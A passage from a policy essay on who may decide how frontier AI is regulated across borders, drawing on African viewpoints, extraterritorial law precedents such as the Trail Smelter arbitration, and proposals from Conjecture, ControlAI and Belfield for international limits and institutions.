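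Liz Orembo, writing in Tech Policy Press, considers the usual worries about frontier models legitimate, but argues that many of the harms Africans experience arise from how institutions use AI. A model that passes every test in London can still do damage in a benefits office where nobody can correct its mistakes. Her argument supports Leicht's focus on deployment, though it doesn't rely on his concern for bargaining power. Others care most about sharing the gains. Okonji (2025), in *Expert*, reports that the Nigerian technology executive Oluwaseun Dania told a UN meeting to measure AI's success by "lives uplifted" as well as by GDP.

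Countries with little leverage can still offer votes, signatures and evidence. The 55 members of the African Union hold more than a quarter of the votes in the UN General Assembly, although the Assembly's resolutions on AI aren't binding. The coalition proposed by Conjecture and ControlAI could not take effect without populous countries, so Nigeria could ask for something in return for signing. ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* sets a more immediate goal of meaningful African representation at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, where the group expects governments to negotiate rules for advanced AI. Earlier summits produced declarations and voluntary promises, so representation may achieve less than the group hopes.

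### Who has the right to decide?

Leicht thinks Americans would rightly take offence at a plan to regulate their economy by "sneaking past the US electorate". Americans can't vote for the European Commission, yet its rules could change the model they use. The objection is weakest when the EU only sets conditions for selling in Europe, because a company that then sells the same model everywhere does so by choice. It is stronger when the EU claims a say over tests that take place in California, before there is anything to sell.

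The United States is poorly placed to object in principle to European rules that reach beyond Europe, because its own laws also apply abroad. In 1945 an American appeals court held that US competition law could cover agreements foreigners made abroad if the agreements were intended to affect the American market and did. American export rules have also stopped the Taiwanese company TSMC from making chips for Huawei. If effects at home justify those laws, they can justify some European rules too.

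The same reasoning raises the opposite question of whether a host state may let its companies impose risks on people in other countries. People in Lagos or Lisbon have no vote on how long an American developer tests a model that could harm them. A case between the United States and Canada supports the view that states may not allow such harm. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and it ordered controls on the smelter.

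The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, a standard that is easier to meet for smoke than for a danger that experts still dispute. Later law has moved towards prevention. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess an industrial project in advance if it might do significant harm across a shared border. By analogy, a host state would have a duty to other countries to ensure that a dangerous model is properly tested before it is trained or released, and perhaps to share the results. It would not have to give them a veto, and no court has applied this rule to AI.

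Conjecture and ControlAI would go much further. Under their proposal, a coalition with a fifth of the world's people could set limits for the rest and treat dangerous AI research as tantamount to an armed attack. The UN Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs, but few governments would accept that a training run counts as an armed attack. A coalition that wanted others to respect its limits would do better to seek much wider consent before using force.

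Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, seeks legitimacy through shared institutions. An international agency would check national rules on frontier AI, and only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models together, which he argues could be more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or a single state. The United States would still lead the project, and countries outside the alliance would have no part in running it. Nigeria could gain access to chips by passing and enforcing the required rules, but it would have no say in those rules without a place in the negotiations.
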